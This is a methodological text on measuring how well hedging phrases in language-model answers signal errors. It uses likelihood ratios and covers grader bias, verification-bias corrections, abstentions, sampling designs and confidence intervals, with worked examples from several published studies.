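The likelihood ratio for a hedge is the share of wrong answers that use the wording, divided by the share of correct answers that use it. Every answer must belong to exactly one level of hedging, including a level for answers with no hedge.

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, published the figures needed for this calculation. Their benchmark, GRACE, pairs factual questions with facts that may be right, incomplete, wrong or contradictory. The model answers in two parts, one based on the supplied facts and the other, beginning "As far as I know", based on its own knowledge. They sorted the claims in the second part by wording and reported how often each group was right. The counts below are each group's size multiplied by its accuracy, rounded to whole answers, and the ratios are calculated from those counts.

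| Wording | Qwen: wrong / correct | Qwen: LR | Llama: wrong / correct | Llama: LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 71 / 28 | 4.1 | 166 / 71 | 3.5 |
| "I believe", "likely" | 70 / 50 | 2.3 | 236 / 248 | 1.4 |
| No hedge word | 726 / 1,032 | 1.1 | 277 / 435 | 0.97 |
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 126 / 500 | 0.41 | 298 / 727 | 0.62 |
| Total | 993 / 1,610 | | 977 / 1,481 | |

The likelihood ratio for Qwen's "not sure" is (71/993) / (28/1,610) = 0.0715 / 0.0174 = 4.1. The phrase therefore multiplies the odds of error by about four, while "I am confident" cuts them by more than half and an answer with no hedge word hardly changes them.

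Combining the levels hides most of this. If "not sure" and "I believe" count as hedges and everything else as unhedged, Qwen has s = 141/993, or 14%, and f = 78/1,610, or 5%, so its LR+ is 2.9 and its LR− is 0.90. The 0.90 is an average of 1.1 for plain answers and 0.41 for emphatic ones, weighted by the number of correct answers in each group. A reader who relied on it would trust the emphatic answers too little and the plain ones slightly too much. For Llama, the combined ratios are 1.9 and 0.75.

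Treating every expression of confidence as a hedge would be worse. Pham Van and Tran list "I am confident" among their hedges, which is harmless in a table that separates levels of confidence. But if a detector flagged every answer containing any such phrase, Qwen's LR+ would be 0.75, and hedging would appear to indicate that an answer was right.

However, these ratios come from an unusual setup. Before each final answer, the researchers had the model write down its knowledge in short notes, and a small trained network estimated how likely each note was to be true. The answer prompt labeled high-scoring notes "I am confident", middling ones "I believe" and low-scoring ones "I am not sure, but possibly", and instructed the model to match its wording to these labels. The ratios therefore largely measure how accurate the network's estimates were, and they don't show what the same words mean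 when a model uses them without these labels.

The setup probably also explains the ratios near 1 for answers with no hedge word. Qwen left out the requested wording in 67% of its claims and Llama in 29%, so whether the wording is missing may depend more on how well the model followed instructions than on how sure it was.

The ratios for the smaller groups are also uncertain. Qwen used "not sure" in only 99 claims, so its ratio of 4.1 has a 95% interval of roughly 2.7 to 6.3. The true uncertainty is greater, because that interval treats the claims as independent, but each GRACE question appears four times with different supplied facts.

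### Does a phrase keep its meaning?

Level-specific ratios are most useful if they carry over to new questions, but most research on this measures predictive values instead, which change with the difficulty of the questions. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025), for example, defines the confidence of a marker, such as "I think", as the accuracy of the answers that contain it.

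Fortunately, overall accuracy is enough to convert it into a likelihood ratio:

LR(marker) = odds of error with the marker / odds of error overall

For Qwen's "not sure", this gives (71/28) / (993/1,610), or 4.1 again. Anyone comparing a phrase across datasets should do this conversion first, because otherwise the effect of harder questions will look like a change in the phrase's meaning.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, ran the widest test, with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each sentence in an answer, they sampled further answers to the same question and measured how many did not contradict the sentence. They averaged this measure over all sentences containing a given phrase and called the result the phrase's marker internal confidence. Another language model extracted the phrases, with a precision of 0.97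 and a recall of 1.0 on 300 samples they labelled by hand. They grouped sentences with no hedge separately.

Confidence was measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A phrase's average confidence on one set of questions predicted the confidence of individual sentences in a new set from the same dataset with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16. When the new questions came from a different dataset, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

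For most of the models Liu and Cohan retested, the difference between hedging and not hedging carried over between datasets much better than the difference between, say, "probably" and "possibly". The rank correlation of a model's phrases between datasets was 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it fell to 0.27 and 0.39 when they left out sentences with no hedge. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, kept its ranking. Liu and Cohan measured agreement between a model's own answers, and a model can repeat the same mistake every time, so their study doesn't directly show whether likelihood ratios are stable.

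Correctness does enter the comparison by Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. They assembled human readings of 115 phrases, based on an average of 336 ratings each, and then worked out which values would best predict whether a model's answers were right. On SciQ, a set of science questions, some of the values for GPT-4o were far from the human ones:

| Phrase | Human reading | Fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
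|---|---|---|
| "absolutely certain" | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| "almost certain" | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| "I think" | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| "very likely" | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| "likely" | 0.66 | 0.00 |

Here "I think" was a better sign of a correct answer than "very likely", the opposite of what most people would assume. The exact values deserve little weight, because a fitted value of 0 for "likely" can hardly mean that every such answer is wrong, and "can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" all received exactly 0.355, which suggests there were few examples of each. But the problem goes beyond a few rare phrases. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, scoring GPT-4o's wording with the human values gave an AUROC of 0.41, worse than chance, while the fitted values gave about 0.6.

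Duan and colleagues also applied values fitted to one model to another model's answers. On SciQ the AUROC stayed between 0.60 and 0.72, so models use these phrases in broadly similar ways. The GRACE figures also show similarity between models. "Not sure" is the strongest sign of error for both, but "I believe" has a ratio of 2.3 for Qwen and 1.4 for Llama, even though the questions and instructions were the same.

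### How prompts change the hedging

All three studies told the models to express uncertainty, and Duan and colleagues also put the list of phrases in the prompt. Ordinary users rarely do either.

Tao and colleagues compared asking models a question plainly with also telling them to hedge when uncertain. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the instruction raised the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4's wording from 0.62 to 0.82 and Qwen3-235B's from 0.51 to 0.70. GPT-5's barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.53. The scoring counts an abstention as zero confidence, so some of the improvement may come from models declining to answer more often rather than from better hedges. More elaborate instructions don't always help. When Liu and Cohan told models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty, the phrases became harder to tell apart by internal confidence in all four models they tried.

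The user's tone can affect hedging just as much. *Demands Are All You Need* put 100 questions to three small commercial models in three ways: with an invitation to add caveats, with nothing added, and with a demand for a straight answer. The average hedging score was 1.59 with the invitation, 0.83 with nothing added and 0.21 with the demand. For the 50 factual questions alone, the scores were 0.81, 0.07 and 0.00, in the same order.

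The experiment didn't record which answers were right, so its results can't be used to calculate likelihood ratios. But the factual questions included who wrote *Hamlet*, and the models presumably got most of them right. If so, most of the hedges that the invitation produced were on correct answers, which raises f. The demand removed hedges from all 150 factual answers. If no answer has a hedge, s and f are both 0, LR− is 1, and a plain answer provides no evidence about whether it is right.

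System instructions, which a developer writes and users normally don't see, can have the same effect. If a company tells its assistant to sound decisive, the likelihood ratios published for the underlying model may be useless to the company's customers.

### What to fix in advance

Researchers studying hedges have to choose a detector, a unit of text, the levels of wording and a prompt before comparing the answers with the answer key. The levels are the most tempting to choose afterwards. Suppose a model has a 30% error rate and uses 20 different phrases ten times each, none of them related to error. There is still about a 62% chance that at least one phrase will accompany six or more wrong answers, giving it an apparent likelihood ratio of 3.5 or higher. Liu and Cohan also required at least ten uses of a phrase, although they found similar results with a minimum of 100. Researchers can look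 for informative phrases in one set of answers and measure their likelihood ratios in another.

The study should state the detector's full word list, or the judge's model and instructions. It should also give the detector's rates of missed hedges and false alarms, separately for wrong and correct answers. For short factual questions, the best unit to check for hedges is usually the sentence or clause that gives the answer, together with any remark elsewhere that refers back to it, such as "I'm not certain of that date". The study should at least separate hedged, unmarked and emphatic answers, with a rule for those that contain both "probably" and "certainly". The prompt, including any system instructions, should match the one that will accompany the eventual readers' questions.

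## Grading and sampling answers without distorting the ratios

An answer's row in the two-by-two table depends on whether it is hedged or plain, and its column on whether the reference standard marks it wrong or correct. The reference standard sometimes misclassifies answers. If an answer key lists only "Peace of Westphalia", a strict grader may reject "the Westphalian treaties" and count a correct answer as wrong.

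### Random grading errors

Many benchmarks grade by exact match, which accepts an answer only if its wording matches one of the reference answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared exact match with human judgments of 141 answers from two models. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers, or 42%, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones.

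Mistakes like these pull the ratios toward 1. Suppose exact match rejects 42% of the invented model's 700 correct answers, at the same rate whether or not they are hedged. Then 294 correct answers are counted as errors, along with the 300 real errors. Only 10% of those 294 answers contain a hedge, compared with 40% of the real errors, so the measured sensitivity falls from 40% to 25%. The false-positive rate stays at 10%, and LR+ drops from 4 to 2.5.

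The table below does the same calculation for two other graders. Their error rates come from a later test by Feng and colleagues, with human labels for 400 answers. One grader is a language model that compares each answer with the reference list. The other, FactForm, is their own design and also gives the model facts retrieved for the question. (Some of these rates are averages of partial scores.)

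| Grader | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Measured LR+ | Measured LR− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| Exact match | 42% | 0% | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| Model with reference list | 20% | 3% | 2.9 | 0.78 |
| FactForm | 8% | 7% | 3.2 | 0.73 |

Grading mistakes that are unrelated to hedging can only pull both ratios towards 1, as long as the grader does better than chance. The distortion is largest for accurate models. If only 5% of the invented model's answers were wrong, a grader that rejected 10% of the correct ones would count 95 correct answers as errors, along with 50 real errors, in every 1,000 answers. The measured LR+ would be 2.0, half its true value.

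Using human graders doesn't solve this if they only check answers against the same list. The labels in EVOUNA, a public collection of graded answers, are based on agreement with the references. Feng and colleagues estimate that when people looked up the facts themselves, about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect turned out to be right, but only about 4% of those labeled correct were wrong.

### Grading errors that depend on the hedge

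If a grader treats hedged and plain answers differently, the ratios can move in either direction. Even a grader that has no special rule for hedging words can do this. A common automatic method scores the overlap between the words in the answer and the reference, and accepts anything above a cut-off such as 0.3. With "1648" as the reference, "It dates from 1648" scores 0.40 on the usual overlap measure, F1, and passes. "I think it dates from 1648, but I'm not sure" scores 0.18 and fails because it is longer.

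Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, proved that grading errors unrelated to a numerical uncertainty score pull its AUROC towards 0.5 at worst, while errors related to the score can make it look better or worse than it is. They then tested eight uncertainty methods on four models and four datasets, using seven automatic graders, and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the grader. Answer length was a competitive sign of error under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but it came last under language-model judges, which agreed best with human ratings of 450 answers.

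Language-model judges may mark an answer down for sounding unsure. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this on 2,000 human-graded answers. GPT-4o added hedges such as "I'm not sure" to each answer without changing its content, and five models judged the plain and hedged versions. As a judge, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain but only 73.7% when they were hedged.

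To see how this affects the ratios, suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 answers wrong and hedges 20% of both its wrong and its correct answers. Its hedges don't help identify errors, so both true ratios are 1. The last two columns show what each judge would measure, calculated from its published accuracy on GPT-4's answers.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted: plain / hedged | Wrong answers caught: plain / hedged | Measured LR+ | Measured LR− |
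|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% / 47.8% | 46.8% / 87.2% | 4.6 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% / 73.7% | 82.1% / 88.6% | 1.7 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% / 88.5% | 91.7% / 88.5% | 0.92 | 1.02 |

With Llama-3-8B as the judge, worthless hedges look better than the informative ones in the original example. GPT-4-turbo is slightly biased the other way. Applying GPT-4o's rates to the original model gives likelihood ratios of 4.1 and 0.67, almost exactly the true ones, because its bias against hedges happens to cancel the dilution from its other mistakes.

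These judges date from 2024, and the larger ones were generally less affected, so current models may well do better. The hedges hardly affected human graders, whose accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones, in groups of 100 answers each.

The simplest precaution is to remove the hedge before grading, so that the judge sees only "1648". Pavlou and colleagues call the corresponding problem in medicine diagnostic review bias. A radiologist who knows that the first test was positive may search the reference scan harder for disease. They also describe incorporation bias, in which the test result forms part of the reference standard. Instructing a judge to reject "non-committal" answers would introduce this bias, because whether an answer counted as an error would depend partly on whether it was hedged.

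People who check an automatic judge should not see its verdict either. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) showed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this would bias the human labels towards it.

### How often do researchers check the grader?

In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 61 (91%) relied on automatic grading, and only 14 of the 61 had compared the grader with human judgments.

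Ilia and Aziz then collected human grades for 1,200 answers from four models and used them to rank seven measures of confidence by AUROC. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the best measure was the model's own stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.92. Automatic judges that agreed well with people lowered that figure by 0.11 on average, and judges with moderate agreement lowered it by 0.22. Poor judges could also inflate the AUROC of a weak measure. For Qwen2.5-7B, they raised the worst measure's AUROC from 0.67 to about 0.96.

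Judges with similar overall agreement with people could still rank the measures quite differently, depending on which answers they got wrong. For hedges, the most useful check is therefore whether the judge makes errors at the same rates on hedged and plain answers.

Grading errors can also make excessive caution look like good judgment. Feng and colleagues used exact-match grades to adjust two models' stated confidence. On new answers, the adjusted scores performed better than the original ones under exact-match grading but worse under human grading. The adjusted scores were often low for correct answers that exact match marked wrong, which improved their results under exact-match grading. With a cut-off of 0.8, a user relying on the adjusted scores would have accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 and rejected only 8 more wrong ones.

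### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Researchers who have human labels for some of the answers can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them. Suppose a judge catches a share c of the real errors and wrongly rejects a share r of the correct answers. If the true share of wrong answers is t, the share that the judge marks wrong is p = c × t + r × (1 − t). Solving for t gives:

t = (p − r) / (c − r)

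This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds confidence intervals.

Likelihood ratios require separate corrections for hedged and plain answers. In the earlier example of worthless hedges, GPT-4o as the judge would mark 45% of the hedged answers and 30% of the plain ones wrong. Measuring c and r separately for each group corrects both figures to 30%, which is right. Using a single pair of rates for all answers (c = 83.4% and r = 11.1%) gives 47% and 26% instead. The resulting LR+ is 2.1, further from the true value of 1 than the uncorrected 1.7.

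*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes the same problem in comparisons between two models. The formula divides by c − r, so a small c − r magnifies any mismatch in the assumed error rates. On a set of biology questions, one judge had a c − r of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In one comparison, using a single pair of rates for both models gave a confident result in favor of the less accurate model.

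The correction also needs enough human labels of each kind. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used the correction to estimate how often models recommend items that aren't in a catalog. For one catalog, the people checking the judge found only three such items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

### What to do with abstentions

The invented model's table leaves out abstentions. Suppose the model gets 1,100 questions and abstains on 100. Researchers can treat those 100 replies in at least three ways: leave them out, count them as errors that the model flagged, or make the model answer anyway and grade the result. For the last option, suppose 80 of the forced answers are wrong.

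| Treatment of abstentions | s | f | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 40% | 10% | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| Count as flagged errors | 55% | 10% | 5.5 | 0.50 |
| Force an answer, and count the abstention as a hedge | 53% | 12.5% | 4.2 | 0.54 |

These are three different tests. The first describes the answers a reader receives. The second gives the model credit for every abstention, even on questions it could have answered. The third measures whether abstaining predicts that the model would have been wrong.

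Forced answers are more informative in their own row. Pavlou and colleagues similarly recommend giving unclear medical results a separate row in a three-row table. Here an abstention has a likelihood ratio of 7.6, a hedge 3.2 and a plain answer 0.54. The ratio for a hedge is below 4 because the comparison group now includes the 80 wrong forced answers. How researchers label requests for clarification also affects the ratios.

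How a study counts abstentions can decide its conclusion. In a follow-up by Feng and colleagues with 144 graded answers, neither the models' stated confidence nor the adjusted version was clearly better when judged against people's grades. When 32 abstentions were counted as failures, the stated confidence was clearly better.

Park, Cho and Lee (2026) report one of the few forced-answer results in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to search for documents and answer questions from them, and to reply "unknown" if the documents didn't contain the answer. They then made it answer the questions it had abstained on. Averaged over seven benchmarks, 10.94% of the forced answers were correct, compared with 53.84% of the answers it gave without being forced.

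Those two percentages are predictive values. The odds of error are 8.1 after an abstention and 0.86 after an answer, so the diagnostic odds ratio is about 9.5. Splitting it into two likelihood ratios also requires the abstention rate. If the model abstained on 5% of questions, the ratios would be 8.7 for an abstention and 0.92 for an answer. If it abstained on 40%, they would be 4.7 and 0.50.

For one benchmark, the missing rate can be recovered exactly. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, and the published percentages fit just one set of counts:

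| | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained, then forced to answer | 17 | 1 |
| Answered willingly | 47 | 60 |

The likelihood ratio of an abstention is (17/64) / (1/61), or 16, and that of a willing answer is (47/64) / (60/61), or 0.75.

For the other benchmarks, the abstention rate can be estimated from the model's accuracy when it had no option to abstain. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, that accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 54.1% for willing answers and 11.7% for forced ones. If removing the option to abstain didn't change the model's other answers, the abstention rate was about (54.1 − 48.4) / (54.1 − 11.7), or 13%. The likelihood ratios are then about 7.1 for an abstention and 0.80 for a willing answer. The same calculation gives an abstention a ratio of about 3.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires combining several facts, and 16 on TriviaQA.

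All of these figures depend on exact-match grading. On Natural Questions, the system's accuracy rose from 48.4% to 63.5% when a language model graded the answers, so many of the answers that exact match marked wrong were probably right.

### Which answers to grade

Grading is expensive if people have to look up the facts, so researchers often grade only some of the answers. How they choose those answers determines what they can estimate.

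| Sampling design | Estimates directly | Cannot estimate alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all answers | Everything in the table | – |
| Separate samples of wrong and correct answers | s, f and both likelihood ratios | Base rate, hedge rate, predictive values |
| Separate samples of hedged and plain answers | Predictive values, diagnostic odds ratio | s, f, both likelihood ratios, base rate |

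A random sample is simplest, but it can waste effort. If a model hedges 2% of its answers, a sample of 500 will contain about ten hedges.

Sampling by correctness suits a study in which grading answers takes little work but detecting hedges takes a lot, as with a panel of human raters. Researchers grade all the answers against a key, and the raters read, say, 200 wrong ones and 200 correct ones. Choosing examples that are too clear can make hedges look like a better test for error than they are. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of 184 medical studies in which designs that recruited sick and healthy people separately tended to overstate a test's performance threefold. Such designs tend to compare the sickest patients with the healthiest controls. Drawing both samples at random from all the wrong and all the correct answers avoids this problem.

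Sampling by hedge suits the opposite case, in which a program can find the hedges but people have to check the facts. It guarantees enough hedged answers, but the raw counts give the wrong ratios. If someone grades 100 hedged and 100 plain answers from the invented model, about 63 of the hedged answers and 22 of the plain ones will be wrong. Those counts give an s of 63/85, or 74%, and an f of 37/115, or 32%. LR+ then appears to be 2.3 instead of 4, and LR− 0.38 instead of 0.67.

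### Partial verification

The same distortion arises without any plan when people check mostly the answers that look doubtful. Medicine calls this partial verification. Suppose a company's reviewers check all 190 of the invented model's hedged answers but only 81 of its 810 plain ones, chosen at random:

| | Wrong | Correct | Graded | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 120 | 70 | 190 | 190 |
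| Plain | 18 | 63 | 81 | 810 |

From the graded answers alone, s is 120/138 (87%) and f is 70/133 (53%), so LR+ is 1.7 and LR− is 0.28. These ratios wrongly make the hedges look nearly useless and the plain answers look fairly safe.

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that the correction uses the proportions among the verified cases to estimate how many unverified cases have the disease. Here 18 of the 81 graded plain answers, or 22.2%, are wrong. Applying that rate to the 729 ungraded plain answers adds 162 wrong answers and 567 correct ones. The plain row becomes 180 wrong and 630 correct, and the ratios return to 4 and 0.67. Giving each graded plain answer a weight of 10 has the same effect.

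*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example with 500 people screened for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 had a biopsy, which found cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 had a biopsy, which found cancer in 5. Counting only the biopsied patients gives a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. Applying the Begg and Greenes correction to those counts gives a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 91%, which raises LR+ from 2.2 to 6.6 and LR− from 0.16 to 0.47.

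The correction works only if the graded answers are a random sample of their pile. If the reviewers had picked the 81 plain answers because they looked suspicious, multiplying by 10 would greatly overstate the number of silent errors. The corrected total can also be unstable, because each silent error the reviewers find counts as ten. By chance, they could easily have found 14 or 22 instead of 18, which would put LR+ at 4.9 or 3.3.

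Reweighting also handles more complicated sampling plans. Feng and colleagues labelled all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with at least one of three other judges, and a random 233 of the other 831. Each of the 233 counted as 831/233, or about 3.6 answers. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* extends the Begg and Greenes method to a table with a third row for unclear test results. This extension would also suit abstentions when forced answers are available for some of them.

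### Differential verification

Differential verification means grading the two groups by different procedures. In cancer screening, a suspicious scan leads to a biopsy, but a normal scan usually leads only to follow-up. Any cancer that goes unnoticed during follow-up counts as a healthy result.

*Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2010) models a test with a true sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 76%, in a population where 1% have cancer. If only 10% of the missed cancers come to light, the apparent sensitivity is 98%. By the paper's formulas, LR− then appears to be 0.02 instead of 0.18, so a normal scan looks far more reassuring than it should.

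A similar problem arises if experts check the hedged answers while a quick automatic judge checks the plain ones. Suppose the judge misses half of the invented model's 180 silent errors and makes no other mistakes. The table then shows 90 silent errors, LR+ rises from 4 to 6.4, and LR− falls from 0.67 to 0.47. Rechecking only the answers whose reasoning traces contain no hedge creates the same kind of imbalance.

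Reweighting can't fix this, because the overlooked errors have been counted as correct answers. The remedy is to grade a random sample from both piles with the better procedure.

### How precise are the ratios?

Even with perfect grading, a ratio from a few hundred answers is uncertain. The usual interval is calculated on the log scale, where the standard error of ln LR+ is:

√(1/hedged wrong − 1/all wrong + 1/hedged correct − 1/all correct)

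For the invented model, this is √(1/120 − 1/300 + 1/70 − 1/700), or 0.134. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.262, and e^0.262 is 1.30. The 95% interval runs from 4/1.30 to 4 × 1.30, or 3.1 to 5.2. The calculation for LR− uses the two plain counts instead of the two hedged ones, which gives a standard error of 0.049 and an interval of 0.61 to 0.73.

With a tenth as many answers in the same proportions, the interval for LR+ would be 1.7 to 9.2. The width of the interval depends most on the smallest count. In the Bamboogle data, only one forced answer was correct, so the likelihood ratio of 16 has an interval of 2.2 to 118.

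If no correct answer has a hedge, f is zero and LR+ is infinite. The common fix is to add 0.5 to all four cells. Suppose a model hedges 4 of 15 wrong answers and none of 35 correct ones. The adjusted LR+ is (4.5/16) / (0.5/36), or 20, with an interval of 1.2 to 354. The value of 20 depends heavily on the choice of 0.5, so the counts and the lower limit are more informative.

The fix is misleading for a model that never hedges. With 15 wrong answers, 35 correct ones and no hedges, adding 0.5 gives an LR+ of 2.25, which reflects only the sizes of the two groups.

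The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. If five models answer the same 200 questions, a confusing question may lead all five to answer wrongly and several to hedge, so the 1,000 answers contain less information than 1,000 independent ones would. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the interval on the log scale should be about 1.5 times as wide.

A bootstrap by question accounts for this. Each repetition draws 200 questions at random with replacement, keeps all five answers to each, rebuilds the tables and recalculates the ratios. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Feng and colleagues and Fiedler both resample whole questions for their own comparisons. If answers were sampled by hedge, the simple formula no longer holds, so each repetition should keep the sampling plan and reapply the weights.

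For the invented model, an interval for LR+ that extends a factor of 1.5 either way requires about 125 wrong answers and 292 correct ones, chosen at random. If the model instead hedged 10% of its wrong answers and 2% of its correct ones, the same precision would require about 700 wrong answers and 1,640 correct ones. As a rough guide, 50 hedged wrong answers and 50 hedged correct ones are enough in either case. When hedging is rare, sampling by hedge is therefore attractive, provided that someone also grades enough plain answers to count the errors among them.

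### What to report

A study of hedges should give readers enough to recalculate the ratios:

- the four cell counts (hedged and wrong, hedged and correct, plain and wrong, plain and correct) for each model and set of questions, before any weighting
- the number of abstentions and of answers that the graders couldn't settle, with the results of any forced answers
- how the researchers chose which answers to grade, and how many hedged and plain answers there were in total
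- the grading procedure, whether the grader could see the hedge, and its error rates against careful human grading, separately for hedged and plain answers
- LR+ and LR− with 95% intervals, and whether those intervals allow for repeated questions

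## What hedges in final answers show

Few studies of hedging publish all four cell counts or enough figures to recover them. Sadi and colleagues come closest for unprompted hedges, which a model adds without being asked how sure it is.

### Five open-weight models

The models were Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Sadi and colleagues took 142 questions from public tests, 78 on general knowledge and 64 on specialist subjects such as clinical medicine. Each question also had a shortened form that left out the main reference. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The full and shortened forms together produced 1,420 replies.

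Two of the researchers graded the replies as correct, wrong or abstentions. They also coded the wording, with "I think" and "might" as hedged, "definitely" as assertive, and everything else as "qualified", including "likely" and answers with no marker of confidence. The calculations below count only the hedged level as a hedge.

Without the 251 abstentions, 1,169 attempted answers remain. The paper gives percentages, and only one set of whole numbers fits them:

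| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 200 |
| Unhedged | 390 | 579 | 969 |
| Total | 518 | 651 | 1,169 |

The likelihood ratios, calculated from these counts, are:

- LR+ = (128/518) / (72/651) = 24.7% / 11.1% = 2.2
- LR− = (390/518) / (579/651) = 75.3% / 88.9% = 0.85

The likelihood ratios reproduce exactly the error rates that Sadi and colleagues published. The odds of error before looking for a hedge are 518/651, or 0.80. Multiplying these odds by the unrounded ratios gives odds of 1.78 for a hedged answer and 0.67 for an unhedged one, which are error rates of 64.0% and 40.2%.

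A hedge therefore raised the chance of error from 44% to 64%, while its absence lowered it only to 40%. The hedge is worth 3.5 decibans of evidence for an error, and its absence is worth 0.7 decibans against one, about the smallest amount of evidence that Good thought a person could notice.

If the answers were independent, the 95% intervals would be 1.7 to 2.9 for LR+ and 0.80 to 0.90 for LR−. But up to ten answers came from the same question. With a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same question, the intervals would widen to about 1.4 to 3.6 and 0.77 to 0.94. Sadi and colleagues also ran a regression that allowed for differences between questions and between models. The odds ratio between hedging and error was 2.45, with an interval of 1.53 to 3.93, close to the table's 2.6. None of these intervals includes 1, so the hedges carried some information about whether an answer was wrong.

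Assertive wording, such as "definitely", seems to have carried no information about whether an answer was correct, or to have been a sign of error. It appeared in 11 wrong answers (2.1%). The published AUROC for the three-level code is 0.56, which is so low that at most 10 of the 651 correct answers can have been assertive. Assertive wording was therefore at least as common in wrong answers as in correct ones, though the counts are very small.

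### Too few hedges, or hedges in the wrong places?

An LR− of 0.85 could mean that the models seldom hedged, or that they hedged correct answers when they should have hedged errors. Their hedge rate separates the two explanations. The models hedged 200 answers and made 518 errors, so even if every hedge had fallen on an error, 318 errors would have had no hedge. The lowest possible LR− was therefore 318/518, or 0.61.

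The models left 390 errors unhedged. Even if every hedge had been on an error, 318 would have remained unhedged. The other 72 were left unhedged because the models hedged 72 correct answers instead. By this count, rare hedging explains about four-fifths of the unhedged errors.

The hedges were still poorly placed. If 200 hedges had been placed at random, about 89 would have been on wrong answers. The models put 128 on wrong answers, which is about a third of the way from chance to all 200.

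Hedging twice as often would have lowered the error rate among unhedged answers almost as much as placing every original hedge on a wrong answer. If the models had hedged twice as many wrong answers and twice as many correct ones, LR+ would have stayed at 2.2 and LR− would have improved from 0.85 to 0.65. About 34% of unhedged answers would then have been wrong, compared with 33% if all 200 original hedges had fallen on errors. But the models would have hedged one in three answers.

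The five models differed considerably. The counts below come from each model's published percentages, and the last column is based on the assumption that the model never hedged a correct answer.

| Model | Wrong answers | Hedged wrong answers | s | Lowest possible LR− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 115 | 22 | 19% | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 102 | 40 | 39% | 0.61 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 110 | 22 | 20% | 0.80 |
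| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 94 | 27 | 29% | 0.71 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 97 | 17 | 18% | 0.82 |

Gemma 4 hedged twice as large a share of its errors as Gemma 3 did. It may be better at flagging errors, or it may hedge more often whether or not it is right. The paper doesn't break down hedges on correct answers by model, but Sadi and colleagues have released the labels, so anyone can calculate those figures.

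For four of the five models, the absence of a hedge could not have lowered the odds that an answer was wrong by as much as a third, regardless of the hedging on correct answers.

### Clarification requests and other coding decisions

A late correction changed the table a lot. The raters had mistakenly marked many replies that only asked for the missing information as wrong, and a few as correct. Both raters scored 19 of these replies and marked all 19 wrong, so their high overall agreement on correctness hid the problem.

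Before the analysis, the researchers reviewed 468 replies that contained clarification or refusal language, with an AI assistant flagging candidates. They relabelled 247 as abstentions, all but nine of them replies to questions with a missing reference. The rest offered a candidate answer and kept their grades. (The other four abstentions were replies that reached the length limit without producing any text.)

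Suppose all 247 had stayed in the table as errors. Many probably contained phrases such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to". If the raters had coded every one as hedged, s would have been 49% (375/765) and LR+ would have doubled to 4.4. If they had coded none as hedged, s would have been 17% and LR+ 1.5. An earlier preprint of the study reported figures from before the correction, which the new version replaces.

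The raters who coded the hedges at first agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.498 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). After rereading the definitions and scoring the wording again, they agreed on all 359 answers they had in common. This suggests that they settled on a shared rule, which makes the coding consistent but doesn't show that other readers would apply the same rule.

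That rule was also strict, since "likely" didn't count as a hedge. If the raters' definition missed 30% of all hedges, equally often on wrong and correct answers, LR+ would still be 2.2, but the true LR− would be 0.77. Also, 27 answers to the shortened questions stated an assumption or noted the missing context. This gives readers some warning, even if the raters didn't code it as a hedge, so the number of errors with no warning may be a little under 390.

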